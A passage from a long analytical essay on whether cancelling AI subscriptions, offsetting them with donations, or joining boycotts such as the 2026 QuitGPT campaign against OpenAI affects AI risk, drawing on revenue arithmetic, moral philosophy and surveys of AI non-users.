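OpenAI, for example, is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 25 times its annualised revenue, and has completed the first $11 billion. If investors keep to that multiple, one cancelled $240-a-year subscription would lower the valuation by $6,000 (25 × $240). To raise the same $11 billion, OpenAI would have to issue new investors about $53 more in shares. The existing shareholders would bear that cost, and the company would have as much to spend on chips as before.

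The argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Slashdot reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue hardly changed between September and November 2026 and ended almost a fifth below the company's internal forecast. The news triggered a sell-off in technology shares, and South Korea's main index fell by 5.2 per cent. Wheatley says that OpenAI needs hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue to pay for the computing it has ordered. In *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*, Constantin (2026) reports that Brockman has since written a memo making "time-discounted revenue" the company's "north star". This measure gives more weight to money earned sooner.

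So revenue matters to investors and managers, even though it pays for only part of the spending. If it stayed low for long enough, OpenAI might have to order fewer chips. But the gap between forecast and actual sales was roughly $12 billion a year, equal to the revenue from 50 million $20-a-month subscriptions, so one person's cancellation would be too small to notice in the figures.

### Cancelling or offsetting

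People worried about AI began arguing about subscriptions soon after OpenAI started selling them in 2023. Most of the debate took place on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where many readers took AI risk seriously and some worked on it.

Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI security, decided to keep paying for ChatGPT and to make an *offset*, a donation meant to cancel the harm done by a purchase. In *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions*, Ladish planned to spend $480 on ChatGPT over two years and to donate $240 each to GovAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

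Ladish thought that OpenAI was behaving recklessly, but also that it would be bad for the world if conscientious people gave up its tools, because they would fall behind in their work, including on AI alignment and policy. By donating, people at least acknowledged that the fee contributed to the problem. Donating might also help people coordinate, since a public and costly commitment shows others that somebody cares.

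A common objection to offsets within effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, is that the donation shouldn't depend on the purchase. People should give wherever their money does the most good, which may have nothing to do with the harm they caused. Ladish called this a decently good point but thought the value of coordination partly answered it.

Ladish also had no principled reason for matching the fee dollar for dollar. It was an obvious amount for people to settle on. In 2024, another forum user claimed that donating less than $1 a month would be enough, and offered to "happily push a button" that gave OpenAI $20 if it also gave $1 to a fund for reducing long-term risks.

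The disagreement comes down to a ratio. Let *h* be the harm done by one more dollar of revenue and *b* the harm prevented by one more dollar donated. The donation that cancels a $20 subscription is then

$20 × *h* ÷ *b*.

Matching the fee is exactly right only if *h* and *b* are equal. A donation of under $1 is enough only if a donated dollar prevents more than twenty times the harm that a dollar of revenue causes. That may be true, because companies spend far more on making AI capable than donors spend on making it safe, so a dollar has more effect in the smaller field. But the forum user admitted giving no argument for the number. Others suspected that safety projects needed people more than money, and that large donors already paid for the best ones. MIRI staff had told Ladish that they could use more money but weren't desperately short of it.

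Offsetting a flight has its own problems, but the price can be calculated. The cheapest carbon offsets that Wynes and co-authors examined cost more than $14 a tonne, so offsetting 1.6 tonnes would cost more than $22 if the offsets worked as advertised. The two proposals for offsetting ChatGPT use were $240 a year and less than $12 a year, and no evidence could settle which was closer to the truth.

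Some people disliked offsetting altogether. One compared it to an animal activist who eats factory-farmed meat because it saves time for helping animals. The comparison doesn't quite work, because eating meat harms particular animals, and a donation that spares others doesn't help them. A subscription harms people only by raising a risk that everyone shares, so a donation that lowers that risk by the same amount leaves nobody worse off. This answers the moral objection but doesn't show how much to give.

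A reply to Ladish's post suggested that the harm might not exist, because income from products could make OpenAI less reckless by freeing it from dependence on venture capitalists, who tend to want quick returns. The writer doubted that product income could compete with venture funding but thought the effect was more likely good than bad. OpenAI now has large sales and is still raising money from investors, which gives the idea little support.

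### Cancelling to put off recruits

Peter McCluskey cancelled an OpenAI subscription in 2024 to discourage good researchers from working there. McCluskey didn't expect a boycott to attract enough attention to influence OpenAI, but thought that a few good researchers going elsewhere might determine whether the company led the field in five years or came a distant third. OpenAI had threatened to take back departing employees' shares unless they signed lifelong promises not to criticise it, which McCluskey regarded as one sign of a company without ethics.

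This plan avoids the problem of the five billionths because OpenAI has few leading researchers and each contributes far more than $240 a year. But the cancellation plays only a small part in the plan, since researchers had to read McCluskey's criticism and believe it, and cancelling could at most show that the criticism was sincere. McCluskey was also willing to keep paying Anthropic, so this was a protest against one company's conduct rather than an example of non-use.

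Another writer that year made a much stronger claim about money, that paying OpenAI $20 a month might be among the worst things that many people regularly did. The writer conceded that one person's payments had only a tiny chance of leading to unsafe AI, but multiplied that chance by a possible harm that included extinction. The writer also urged readers to avoid the free version, because their data might be worth more to the company than their fees.

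As in 2023, the usual reply was that people worried about AI would lose a useful tool. One participant said ChatGPT greatly increased a whole team's productivity, and thought it very unlikely that a small fee seriously sped up AI development. This is a good reason for someone who works on AI safety to keep a subscription, because if the tool saves even an hour a month on useful work, that hour is probably worth more than keeping $20 from OpenAI.

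It is a much weaker reason for most worried people, who don't work on AI safety and may use a chatbot mainly to plan holidays. If they stopped, they would lose some convenience, but it wouldn't set back AI safety research. As a compromise, someone who used to work on climate change suggested using ChatGPT for work but not for entertainment, as climate campaigners may fly to conferences while trying to cut down elsewhere. Another suggestion was to pay OpenAI per query through its interface for programmers. A typical user paid the company far less this way than by subscribing and kept most of the tool's usefulness, but lost features such as uploading documents.

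### The argument that one person makes no difference

Philosophers were arguing about tiny contributions to large harms long before chatbot subscriptions existed. In 2005 Walter Sinnott-Armstrong imagined driving a petrol-hungry car on a Sunday afternoon just for fun. Global warming will happen without the drive, and the drive alone wouldn't cause it. Sinnott-Armstrong considered many moral principles and found none that clearly made the drive wrong, but he thought people did have a duty to press their governments to act on climate change.

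The same reasoning applies to AI. OpenAI will train the same models on the same dates whether or not one more person subscribes. If subscribing changes nothing, its effects can't make it wrong, and cancelling can't reduce AI risk.

One reply uses expected value, as with a vote, whose expected effect on emissions is the election's effect multiplied by the chance that one vote decides it. Shelly Kagan's example is a butcher who orders chickens 25 at a time. Most purchases don't change how many chickens the farm kills, but every 25th triggers a new order. Each customer who buys a chicken therefore has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 deaths. The expected effect is one death, the same as if the butcher ordered chickens one at a time.

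Suppose, similarly, that OpenAI buys computing power in $1 billion blocks and orders one block fewer whenever its annual revenue falls by $1 billion. A $240 cancellation then has roughly a 1 in 4 million chance of triggering a smaller order. Almost all cancellations would change nothing, but one that did trigger a smaller order would cut spending on computing by $1 billion, so the expected cut from each cancellation is $240.

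Mark Budolfson has objected that real businesses have slack. Shops throw away unsold chickens and suppliers have other buyers, so a single purchase may be far less likely to change production than the example implies. AI companies have even more slack. OpenAI already spends twice what it earns, and if investors make up lost revenue, the expected cut could be much less than $240. The expected-value reply shows that cancelling has some expected effect, but not that the effect is large enough to be worth the trouble.

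Pointing out that extinction would be an immense loss doesn't help much either. There is a minute chance that the $20 leads to catastrophe, but also a minute chance that it helps to prevent one, for instance by paying for a safety test or by keeping a more careful company ahead of a less careful one. Multiplying either chance by everyone who might ever live gives a huge number. Only the difference between the two chances matters, and nobody knows how large it is.

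High stakes would also increase the value of anything else a person might do about AI risk. If $20 less for OpenAI is worth a great deal because extinction is at stake, then so is $20 given to an AI safety group or half an hour spent writing to a senator. Non-use therefore needs to be compared with those alternatives.

The other main reply is that people can be responsible for a harm without making a difference to it. Christopher Kutz's best-known example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that no single crew changed the result, yet it would be odd to say that none of the airmen bore any responsibility. Kutz thinks that knowingly taking part in a joint attack is enough to make them complicit. On this view, people might refuse to pay an AI company simply because they don't want to take part in what it is doing.

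Subscribers take part much less directly than bomber crews. The airmen meant to help bomb the city, whereas most subscribers want help with everyday tasks such as spreadsheets and have no wish to build superintelligence. The charge of complicity is more serious for the company's engineers and investors, who share its aims. Complicity is also hard to avoid completely, because people who cancel still deal with shops and banks that use AI, and switching to another frontier developer only changes whose project they support.

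Some people will still feel that they shouldn't pay for something they believe could kill everyone, and calculations about revenue can't prove them wrong. Avoiding complicity is a reason to refuse, but it gives no grounds for expecting the danger to shrink. One vegetarian in the 2023 debate made this distinction, refusing meat on principle whatever the effect on farms but judging actions on AI risk by their likely results, because "a moral stance means nothing in a world where we lose".

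## Who already avoids AI, and what avoiding it signals

Many people already do without AI, but most of them aren't refusing it on principle, as a vegetarian might refuse meat. A Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people in February 2026 found that 51 per cent of American adults never use a chatbot (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Why don't people use chatbots?*).

Other surveys give very different figures, largely because they measure different things. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers any use of or interaction with AI in the past month, which includes far more than chatbots. YouGov asked Britons about the past year. Lee's *AI 챗봇 안 쓰는 미국 성인 51%, 거절인가 밀려남인가* (2026) describes a South Korean government survey that included children as young as three.

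| Who, and when | What counts as non-use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US adults, February 2026 | Never using a chatbot | 51% |
| US adults, June to July 2026 | No use of or contact with AI in the past month | 21% |
| UK adults, December 2025 | No use of AI in the past year | 37% |
| South Koreans aged three and over, reported March 2026 | Not using generative AI | 55.5% |

The figure in the second row rose from 16 to 21 per cent in four months, and most of the same people answered both times. Over the same period, the share using AI almost every day fell from 22 to 16 per cent. This may be a blip, since *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), the main report on the Pew survey, records a substantial rise in chatbot use since 2024.

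King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports that 42 per cent of British adults were deliberately limiting their AI use in June 2026, mostly because of privacy and security concerns.

### Uninterested, unable or unwilling

Pew gave non-users five possible reasons. Sixty per cent said lack of interest was a major reason, 54 per cent worried about their personal information, 45 per cent distrusted the answers and 29 per cent didn't know how to use a chatbot. Only 3 per cent said fear of being judged was a major reason. None of the five reasons was about harm to anyone else, so the survey can't show how many people refuse on principle.

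Lee reports that about half of non-users in South Korea had no interest in generative AI or no need for it. About a quarter of those over 60 didn't know how to use it, so telling them to abstain would be pointless.

The reasons people give for avoiding AI can depend heavily on how researchers ask. Inflection AI's *Taking no seriously* describes 101 non-users who first explained themselves in their own words. Most said they had no use for a chatbot, and those with deeper objections usually gave a practical reason as well. When the company then showed them a list of 25 possible reasons, they ticked 6.2 on average, and 62 per cent ticked environmental impact. Inflection AI sells AI and the sample is small, but the pattern is believable. People who have never needed a chatbot can easily agree that chatbots are bad for the planet, because agreeing doesn't require them to give anything up. A better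 test would be whether they would still refuse to use a chatbot if it became useful to them.

Other evidence suggests that people who refuse AI on principle are a minority. In TechRadar's *Has the AI novelty worn off?*, 10 per cent of respondents cited philosophical opposition to AI as a barrier to using it, and 11 per cent cited its environmental and energy impact. Americans under 30 are the most likely to expect AI to harm society, yet only 34 per cent of them avoid chatbots, compared with 77 per cent of those aged 65 and over. If people avoided AI mainly on principle, young people would avoid it more than older people do.

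Whether people use AI is somewhat related to their opinion of it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 54 per cent of non-users expected AI to affect the country badly over the next ten years, compared with 29 per cent of heavy users. This doesn't show that disapproval kept the non-users away, because people who find a tool useful may come to think better of it.

### What refusers object to

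Professional artists are among the people who most firmly refuse to use AI. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 of them. Eighty-five per cent never used generative AI in their work, and 99 per cent disliked it. The researchers checked the portfolios or other credentials of those they recruited online. But they recruited through artists' own networks and advertised a study of AI's effects on the workplace, which probably attracted people with grievances, so the percentages don't describe artists in general.

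The artists' best-known objection is that companies trained image generators on their work without permission. One illustrator tried two early generators but stopped using them after learning where the training images came from. Unlike most people, artists also avoid AI to protect their livelihoods. Eighty per cent believed they were competing with generative AI, and 54 per cent said it had reduced their income.

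Scientists who write their own software have less to lose, but a good number still refuse to use AI on ethical grounds. In *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*, O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025) surveyed 868 such scientists, mostly at American universities. They asked those who had never tried AI programming tools or had stopped using them to explain why, and received 210 written answers.

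| Reason for not using AI programming tools | Answers, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| It would stop them learning to program | 45 |
| Ethical concerns | 45 |
| They don't need it | 42 |
| It doesn't save time | 41 |
| It makes mistakes | 40 |
| Existing tools are good enough | 21 |
| They don't know the tools | 19 |

An answer could count under several headings, and the table leaves out the rarer headings. Of the 45 ethical answers, 25 mentioned the environment and 24 mentioned how AI companies behave or make their products, including training on copyrighted work. Because the scientists answered in their own words, these objections are better evidence of conviction than the boxes ticked in Inflection AI's survey. But the 45 answers came from only about 5 per cent of participants.

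Eugen Rochko, who founded the social network Mastodon, makes most of these complaints in *Objections to "AI"*. He argues that language models depend on stolen work, waste energy, move power from ordinary people to a few billionaires and make genuine information harder to find.

### Where catastrophe comes in

AI risk rarely appears among the reasons people give for not using AI. Pew didn't offer it as an option. O'Brien and colleagues sorted the ethical answers into six groups, none about catastrophe. They made a separate group for the worry that AI erodes programmers' skills, which came up only twice, so they would probably have made one for catastrophe if more than one or two scientists had raised it. But a question about programming tools is unlikely to make people think of extinction, and a few such fears might have been counted in the group about companies and their practices.

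Many people who are afraid of AI still use it. In the YouGov survey, 75 per cent of Britons were concerned that AI could threaten humanity, and 59 per cent had used it frequently or occasionally in the past year. Even if all of the 25 per cent who weren't concerned had used it, at least 34 per cent of Britons were both concerned and using AI.

A campaign to avoid AI because of AI risk would therefore start with few followers. It could ally with people who object to data centres or the use of artists' work, but their demands are different. An AI company could satisfy many of these objectors by paying every illustrator and running entirely on wind power, and its next model could still be just as dangerous.

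### Refusing AI for the climate

When people avoid AI because of its energy use, they are taking a household action against climate change, and the saving can be estimated. Masley puts 100 chatbot prompts at about 28 grams of carbon dioxide, including a share of training and of making the hardware. Somebody who sent 100 a day and then stopped would save

28 g × 365 ≈ 10 kg a year.

That is about twice what a reusable shopping bag saves, 1/50 of what a vegetarian diet saves and 1/160 of what skipping a transatlantic return flight saves. It is about 0.08 per cent of the average North American footprint. (Masley gives 0.007 per cent, which doesn't fit the 28 grams.) Giving up even 2,000 prompts a day would save only 0.2 tonnes a year.

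These estimates come from one blogger and cover only text. Making videos or running AI agents for hours takes much more computing. The industry has also grown since 2024, when, by the same estimates, all AI produced about 0.07 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. Even if the figure for a single text prompt were several times too low, quitting AI would still save far less than giving up meat.

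Each person's water use is similarly small. Google said in 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.26 millilitres of water at the data centre. At 100 prompts a day, that is about 9.5 litres a year, or roughly a minute in the shower. The figure excludes training and the water that power stations use. A large data centre can still strain a dry town's supply, but residents can influence that more by taking part in planning meetings than by closing their chatbot accounts.

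### AI vegans

People who refuse to use AI on principle are sometimes called "AI vegans". David Joyner of Georgia Tech made the comparison in 2025. Vegans object to the treatment of animals, the environmental impact of meat and its effects on their own health. AI vegans have parallel objections to the treatment of artists and writers, the environmental impact of data centres and the effects of AI on their own thinking. The last objection is close to that of the scientists who feared they would never learn to program.

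Vegans have an easier rule to follow than people who avoid AI. A food either contains animal products or it doesn't, and packets usually list the ingredients. Someone avoiding AI has to decide whether spam filters, satnavs and automatic subtitles count, and products seldom have a label showing that they use AI.

Vegans can also get a bad reputation. In a 2012 study by Julia Minson and Benoît Monin, 47 per cent of meat-eaters gave negative words when asked what they associated with vegetarians. The more they expected vegetarians to look down on them, the more negative the words were. Meat-eaters also rated vegetarians lower after imagining how vegetarians would judge them. An AI campaigner who makes a point of not using chatbots could provoke the same resentment in the half of the population that uses them.

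Refusing to use AI can earn respect from people who already agree with that choice. In *Gen Z Is Turning Against AI in an Incredible Way* (Tangermann, 2026), a former Silicon Valley worker says that nobody in her immediate circle uses AI except friends in computer science. Some artists surveyed by Jiang and colleagues won clients because they didn't use it. One scientific illustrator said that getting caught with AI art was "a death sentence" in any serious field. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (Taylor, Mire and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 15 queer artists and describes their non-use as collective resistance. Where a profession or a group of friends expects people to refuse, each refusal makes the next one easier, an effect that calculations of lost revenue leave out.

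### Practising what one preaches

Personal conduct can also affect whether an audience listens. Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber tested this for climate change in online experiments with Americans, published in 2016. Participants read about a climate researcher who gave a talk advising people to use less energy. Versions of the story differed in the speaker's own habits, such as flying or using a lot of energy at home. Participants found speakers with large carbon footprints less credible and said they were less willing to follow their advice.

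The same team extended the work to public policy in 2019. A large footprint again badly damaged the speaker's credibility and weakened the audience's intentions to save energy. It also lowered support for the policies the speaker recommended. Speakers who had since cut their emissions recovered much of the lost credibility, so someone with high past emissions can still be persuasive.

The 2019 results are more relevant because AI campaigners mostly ask for political action. They suggest that asking only for a change in the law doesn't fully protect a speaker from the charge of inconsistency. But both studies measured participants' stated intentions and opinions after they read about an imaginary person, not whether they used less electricity or wrote to a politician.

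The effect may also be weaker for AI. A climate researcher who flies adds directly to the problem she describes, while a chatbot user contributes only remotely to AI risk. Audiences may not see that difference, and they can easily remember that an advocate pays for a product she says could kill everyone. But an advocate who never uses AI may seem not to know what it can do. A climatologist doesn't need to fly to understand carbon dioxide, but someone who warns about the abilities of the latest models is more convincing after trying them.

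The equivalent experiment for AI would be cheap to run. It would compare audience reactions to a speaker who warns about AI and either pays for a chatbot, uses a free one, or has given them up. Until someone runs it, the climate results are a reason for prominent campaigners to think about what they pay for, and perhaps to be ready to explain it. The results are much less relevant to ordinary supporters, because no audience is examining their habits.

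### The charge of hypocrisy

AI's critics already face this accusation. TechSpot's *Would you really give up ChatGPT to shut down data centers?* (2026) reports that in October Cyrus Beschloss, the head of Verb, said of people who oppose data centres and AI in general that "they're using it". He doubted they would find it easy to choose between getting rid of data centres and keeping ChatGPT. Beschloss has an interest in the answer, because Verb runs a marketplace where people sell their personal data, including for training AI.

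TechSpot supports the charge by noting that opposition to AI and use of it are both growing, but the opponents and the users could be different people. The Annenberg Public Policy Center has better evidence because it asked the same people about both opposition and use.

| View, June to July 2026 | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government does too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |
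| Oppose new data centres in their area | 64% | 60% | 60% |

Most heavy users, meaning people who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, want more regulation and don't want a data centre nearby. So Beschloss is right that many critics use AI, though not all do.

Whether that makes them hypocrites depends on what they are asking for. Using a product is compatible with wanting rules for it. People who drive to work can campaign for lower speed limits, and people who support higher taxes don't usually send the treasury extra money. They want a rule that binds everybody, because acting alone would burden them and change almost nothing. Likewise, a person can use today's chatbots and consistently support a ban on superintelligence, which nobody has built yet. A supporter of safety testing doesn't need to make Beschloss's choice between all the data centres and none.

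The charge is fairer against some other positions. Someone who tells friends that using ChatGPT is wrong and then uses it at home is a hypocrite in the ordinary sense. Heavy users who oppose a data centre in their own area have a different problem, since the computing they rely on has to happen near somebody. They may have good local reasons, such as noise or water use, but objecting to a nearby site doesn't amount to a policy on AI.

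Giving up AI wouldn't end such accusations. After the British broadcaster Natasha Devon complained about AI on the radio in August 2026, many replies insisted that nobody could be concerned about it without being vegan. Devon (2026), in *My Week*, attributes these replies to bots. They had a point about carbon, since a vegetarian diet saves about fifty times as much as giving up 100 prompts a day. But Devon was also worried about unemployment, surveillance and voice cloning, which a change of diet wouldn't help with.

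### How far anyone can avoid it

Avoiding AI completely is difficult because companies have put it into things people already use. According to Gottfried and colleagues, 60 per cent of American adults read the AI summaries above search results, while 49 per cent use chatbots. So at least 11 per cent read the summaries without using a chatbot, and some of them presumably think they don't use AI. Another 10 per cent weren't sure whether they had read a summary. About a third of adults have a smart speaker, and about a fifth have a doorbell with AI features.

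This matters for anyone who wants to withhold support from the leading developers, which include Google. A person who has never opened a chatbot but looks everything up on Google, and sees its adverts, may be worth more to the company than an occasional user of its free chatbot.

Opting out can also mean giving up software or updates. One illustrator "dropped Adobe entirely" for fear that the company would train AI on clients' work, according to Jiang and colleagues. A graphic designer kept Photoshop but avoided updating it, and repeatedly had to switch off new features. Kate Devlin, who heads the institute behind the King's College London report, argues that people need a real choice about when AI applies to them and the ability to opt out where it matters. That would require pressure on companies or a change in the law.

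Employers leave some people little choice about using AI. In the Pew survey, 38 per cent of employed Americans used chatbots for work tasks. About a third of the artists said that bosses or clients encouraged them to use generative AI. One artist's manager said that employees who wanted a future in the company had to embrace it, and another artist found the encouragement so strong that it felt mandatory. Freelancers had more freedom, and some chose clients who disliked AI. A campaign asking everyone to stop using AI would therefore be much harder for an office worker with a keen manager to follow than for a retired teacher.

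People who dislike AI sometimes use it anyway. Of the 15 artists whom Taylor and colleagues interviewed, eight never used generative AI, six used it rarely and one sometimes. One of the occasional users strongly disliked it, while one who never used it was neutral. Alice Cecile, a programmer alarmed by where AI is heading, argues in *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough* (2026) that people can't boycott AI out of existence and must adapt to it even if they don't adopt it.

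People who manage to avoid AI have trouble showing it, since nobody can tell that a colleague wrote a report without a chatbot. Someone who abstains on principle also looks like someone who was never interested, and the second group is much larger. Even artists, who have more reason than most to prove they don't use AI, struggle to do so. One began recording the process of making most pieces after seeing other artists falsely accused of using AI. Most people have no such record, so they have to mention that they avoid AI if they want their choice to influence anyone.

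## What boycotts of AI companies have achieved

A *boycott* is an organised refusal to buy or use a product, with a named target and usually a demand. It makes the reason for the refusal public. When one person cancels a subscription on their own, the company can't tell whether they objected to its conduct or wanted to save $20. The best-known boycott of an AI company is QuitGPT, which began in early 2026 and asks people to give up ChatGPT, mainly because of OpenAI's politics. In September 2026 Gary Marcus proposed another, based on the risk of catastrophe.

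### From donations to the Pentagon

QuitGPT began after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. MAGA Inc. is a pro-Trump super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on American elections. The couple were the largest donors in its year-end report, though Crypto.com gave more over the whole of 2025.

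The organisers, who call themselves democracy activists, soon added other complaints. On its website in February, QuitGPT objected that the immigration agency ICE screened job applicants' résumés with a tool running on GPT-4. It also listed adverts in ChatGPT, the environmental impact of data centres, and users who had lost touch with reality after long conversations. None of the listed complaints was about the risk of an AI catastrophe. The closest was about a second super PAC, which OpenAI had helped to launch and which attacks politicians who want to regulate AI.

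The campaign's first Instagram post got 20 million views, and the actor Mark Ruffalo urged his followers to join. The organisers counted 700,000 people committed to the boycott in February, according to Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral*.

On 27 February, talks between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic broke down. The department wanted unrestricted access to Anthropic's models, but Anthropic wouldn't allow their use for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Within hours, OpenAI agreed to put its own models on the military's classified network. Farrant's *Cancel ChatGPT* reported 1.5 million boycott supporters in the days that followed, and FOX 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* soon reported 2.5 million.

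OpenAI made a partial concession almost immediately. Nolan (2026) reported on 3 March, in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, that the company was amending its Pentagon contract to forbid the use of its AI for domestic surveillance of Americans. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the original deal "opportunistic and sloppy".

This is the closest QuitGPT has come to a victory, but it is hard to say how much the boycott contributed. The organisers also credit pressure from OpenAI's employees, and a rival was gaining customers because it had refused the same terms. QuitGPT's rally outside OpenAI's headquarters, planned for 3 March, came too late to be the cause, since Nolan's story was out by six that morning in San Francisco. The amendment also left the contract in place and was unrelated to the donations that started the campaign.

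In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview published by the whistleblowing charity Psst.org in spring 2026, organisers of the ChatGPT boycott claimed four and a half million supporters. They were still waiting for OpenAI's executives to stop their political donations. In June, as OpenAI prepared to go public, *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) described the campaign as led by young people. The campaign seems to have attracted little press attention since.

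### What the totals count

The organisers' total grew more than 250-fold in about three months. The figure of over a million comes from an essay by the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, one of the campaign's first well-known promoters. The Guardian published the essay, and the Irish Examiner republished it as *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*.

| Date in 2026 | Total | What people had done | Reported by |
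|---|---|---|---|
| February | 17,000 | Signed a pledge saying they had cancelled or would cancel | TechRadar |
| February | 700,000 | "Committed" to the boycott | Tom's Guide |
| Early March | Over 1 million | "Answered the call" | Irish Examiner |
| Early March | 1.5 million | Cancelled, shared posts or signed up | Farrant |
| Early March | 2.5 million | Cancelled, pledged to stop, or shared news of the boycott | FOX 13 |
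| By early May | 4.5 million | Joined through social media or the petition | *Raving Against the Machine* |

Only the first row is close to a count of lost customers. A footnote on the campaign's website explained that the later totals included anyone who had shared the boycott on social media or joined on the site. People could join by ticking any of several boxes on a form, including "I cancelled my subscription". The later totals could therefore include people who had never used ChatGPT, and part of the increase from 17,000 to 700,000 in a single month probably came from counting more kinds of support.

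The organisers estimate that they directly caused over 200,000 cancellations, about one for every 22 supporters. Psst.org did not verify the figure. OpenAI reported having over 50 million subscribers that spring, so if the estimate is right, it lost less than half a per cent of them to the boycott. A loss of that size is easy to miss among ordinary cancellations, which would number a million a month if only 2 per cent of subscribers left.

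The organisers add that these cancellations took $1.5 billion off OpenAI's market value. No stock exchange listed OpenAI's shares, so this can't be a fall in a quoted price. The organisers seem to have multiplied the lost revenue by a ratio of company value to revenue. At $20 a month, 200,000 subscriptions bring in $48 million a year, and a company valued at 31 times its revenue would be worth about $1.5 billion less without them.

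Independent estimates confirm that deletions of the ChatGPT app rose, though by less than the campaign says. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports figures from Sensor Tower, an analytics firm that estimates how many people install, open and delete apps. On Saturday 28 February, US deletions were 295 per cent higher than on the day before, while the organisers say "almost 600%". Over the four days to 3 March, deletions were about three times the previous month's average.

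ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13 per cent that Saturday and by another 5 per cent on Sunday. But the number was only 2 per cent lower than a week earlier, so much of the fall may have been the usual weekend dip. Worldwide, daily use rose by 3 per cent on the Monday. Deleting the app also doesn't cancel a subscription, and users can reinstall it in a minute.

ChatGPT kept growing. It had about 900 million weekly users in late February, and OpenAI announced in the summer that it had passed a billion, according to CTV News. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion weekly users at the end of September. That figure may cover more of the company's products than the February one did. If the two are comparable, the increase is 300 million people, or 67 times the highest total QuitGPT has claimed.

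The boycott could still have slowed that growth. OpenAI was behind its own plans, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) describes. But the company had aimed to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and it missed that target before QuitGPT existed. The article attributes the missed sales targets to Anthropic's gains among programmers and businesses.

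### If ten million people left

Alberto, in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, worked out in March what a much larger boycott would cost OpenAI. Suppose ten million people leave and 5 per cent of them were paying, which is roughly the proportion of subscribers among all users. The company then loses

10,000,000 × 0.05 = 500,000 subscriptions,

and at $20 each that is $10 million a month. Alberto compares this with OpenAI's revenue target for 2026, about $30 billion, and gets 0.33 per cent. The correct figure is slightly higher, because twelve months at $10 million come to $120 million, which is 0.4 per cent of $30 billion. OpenAI's revenue has since grown to about $50 billion a year, which brings the share down to 0.24 per cent.

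The 5 per cent figure is the weakest part of the estimate. QuitGPT began by asking subscribers to cancel, so its followers may be more likely to pay than the average user. The last row below shows the estimate if all ten million were subscribers.

| Who leaves | Subscriptions lost | Revenue lost in a year | Share of $30 billion | Share of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The organisers' own estimate | 200,000 | $48 million | 0.16% | 0.10% |
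| Ten million users, 5% paying | 500,000 | $120 million | 0.4% | 0.24% |
| Ten million subscribers | 10 million | $2.4 billion | 8% | 4.8% |

OpenAI's managers would certainly notice if ten million people, a fifth of its subscribers at the time, cancelled. Nothing suggests that QuitGPT came near that number. Alberto reckons that OpenAI would have to lose 500,000 subscriptions a month for a year before the losses came up in a discussion of quarterly results.

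Bregman sees the same company as fragile. He says OpenAI was on course to lose $14 billion in 2026, its market share had dropped from 69 to 45 per cent in a year, and investors were watching its subscriber numbers "like hawks". The market share is the least convincing of these points. It measures use of chatbot apps in the United States between January 2025 and January 2026, so nearly all of the fall came before the boycott. Much of the lost share went to Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok through ordinary competition. ChatGPT also gained users while losing share, because the market was growing fast enough.

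Bregman's argument about investors is stronger. OpenAI depends on them to cover its losses, and bad news about customers could make them less willing to invest. But investors would want to know whether customers were leaving over a political donation or for a rival's better product. The second should worry them far more, because an apology won't bring those customers back.

### Where the leavers went

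QuitGPT doesn't ask anyone to stop using AI. Its website recommends several small services that promise more privacy, along with Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, and warns against using Grok. The organisers told Psst.org that they are "not an anti-AI movement", and Bregman uses AI tools at work every day.

Many people took the advice, or had the same idea. Claude rose from outside the top 100 apps in Apple's American store in late January to first place on 28 February. Its income from in-app subscriptions rose by 28 per cent on 27 February and by another 25 per cent the next day, and on 2 March it had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still about 60 times as large, so if 1 per cent of its mobile users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by about 60 per cent.

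The organisers want to punish OpenAI for its politics, and a customer who moves to Claude does that as much as one who goes back to pen and paper. For someone worried about AI risk, the difference matters a great deal, because the customer who moves to Claude is still paying a frontier developer. Even if QuitGPT succeeded completely, and ChatGPT closed and all its users moved to competitors, the danger might be about the same.

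If many customers switched developers, they could reduce AI risk by rewarding restraint. Anthropic turned down terms that its chief executive said went beyond what today's technology can "safely and reliably do". It risked a contract worth up to $200 million, and the government told its agencies to stop using the company's products. New customers made up for some of the lost business. If companies learn that refusing dangerous work brings in subscribers, they may refuse more often. But the public could follow this dispute because it was about surveillance and autonomous weapons, and a company that delayed a model for three months of extra testing probably wouldn't reach the top of the app charts.

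QuitGPT's only demand that would affect AI risk if met is that OpenAI's executives stop funding the super PAC that opposes AI regulation. Bregman puts the super PAC's funds at $125 million. Removing that much money from elections could well do more for AI safety, through its effect on politics, than moving 200,000 people to another chatbot.

### A boycott of the technology

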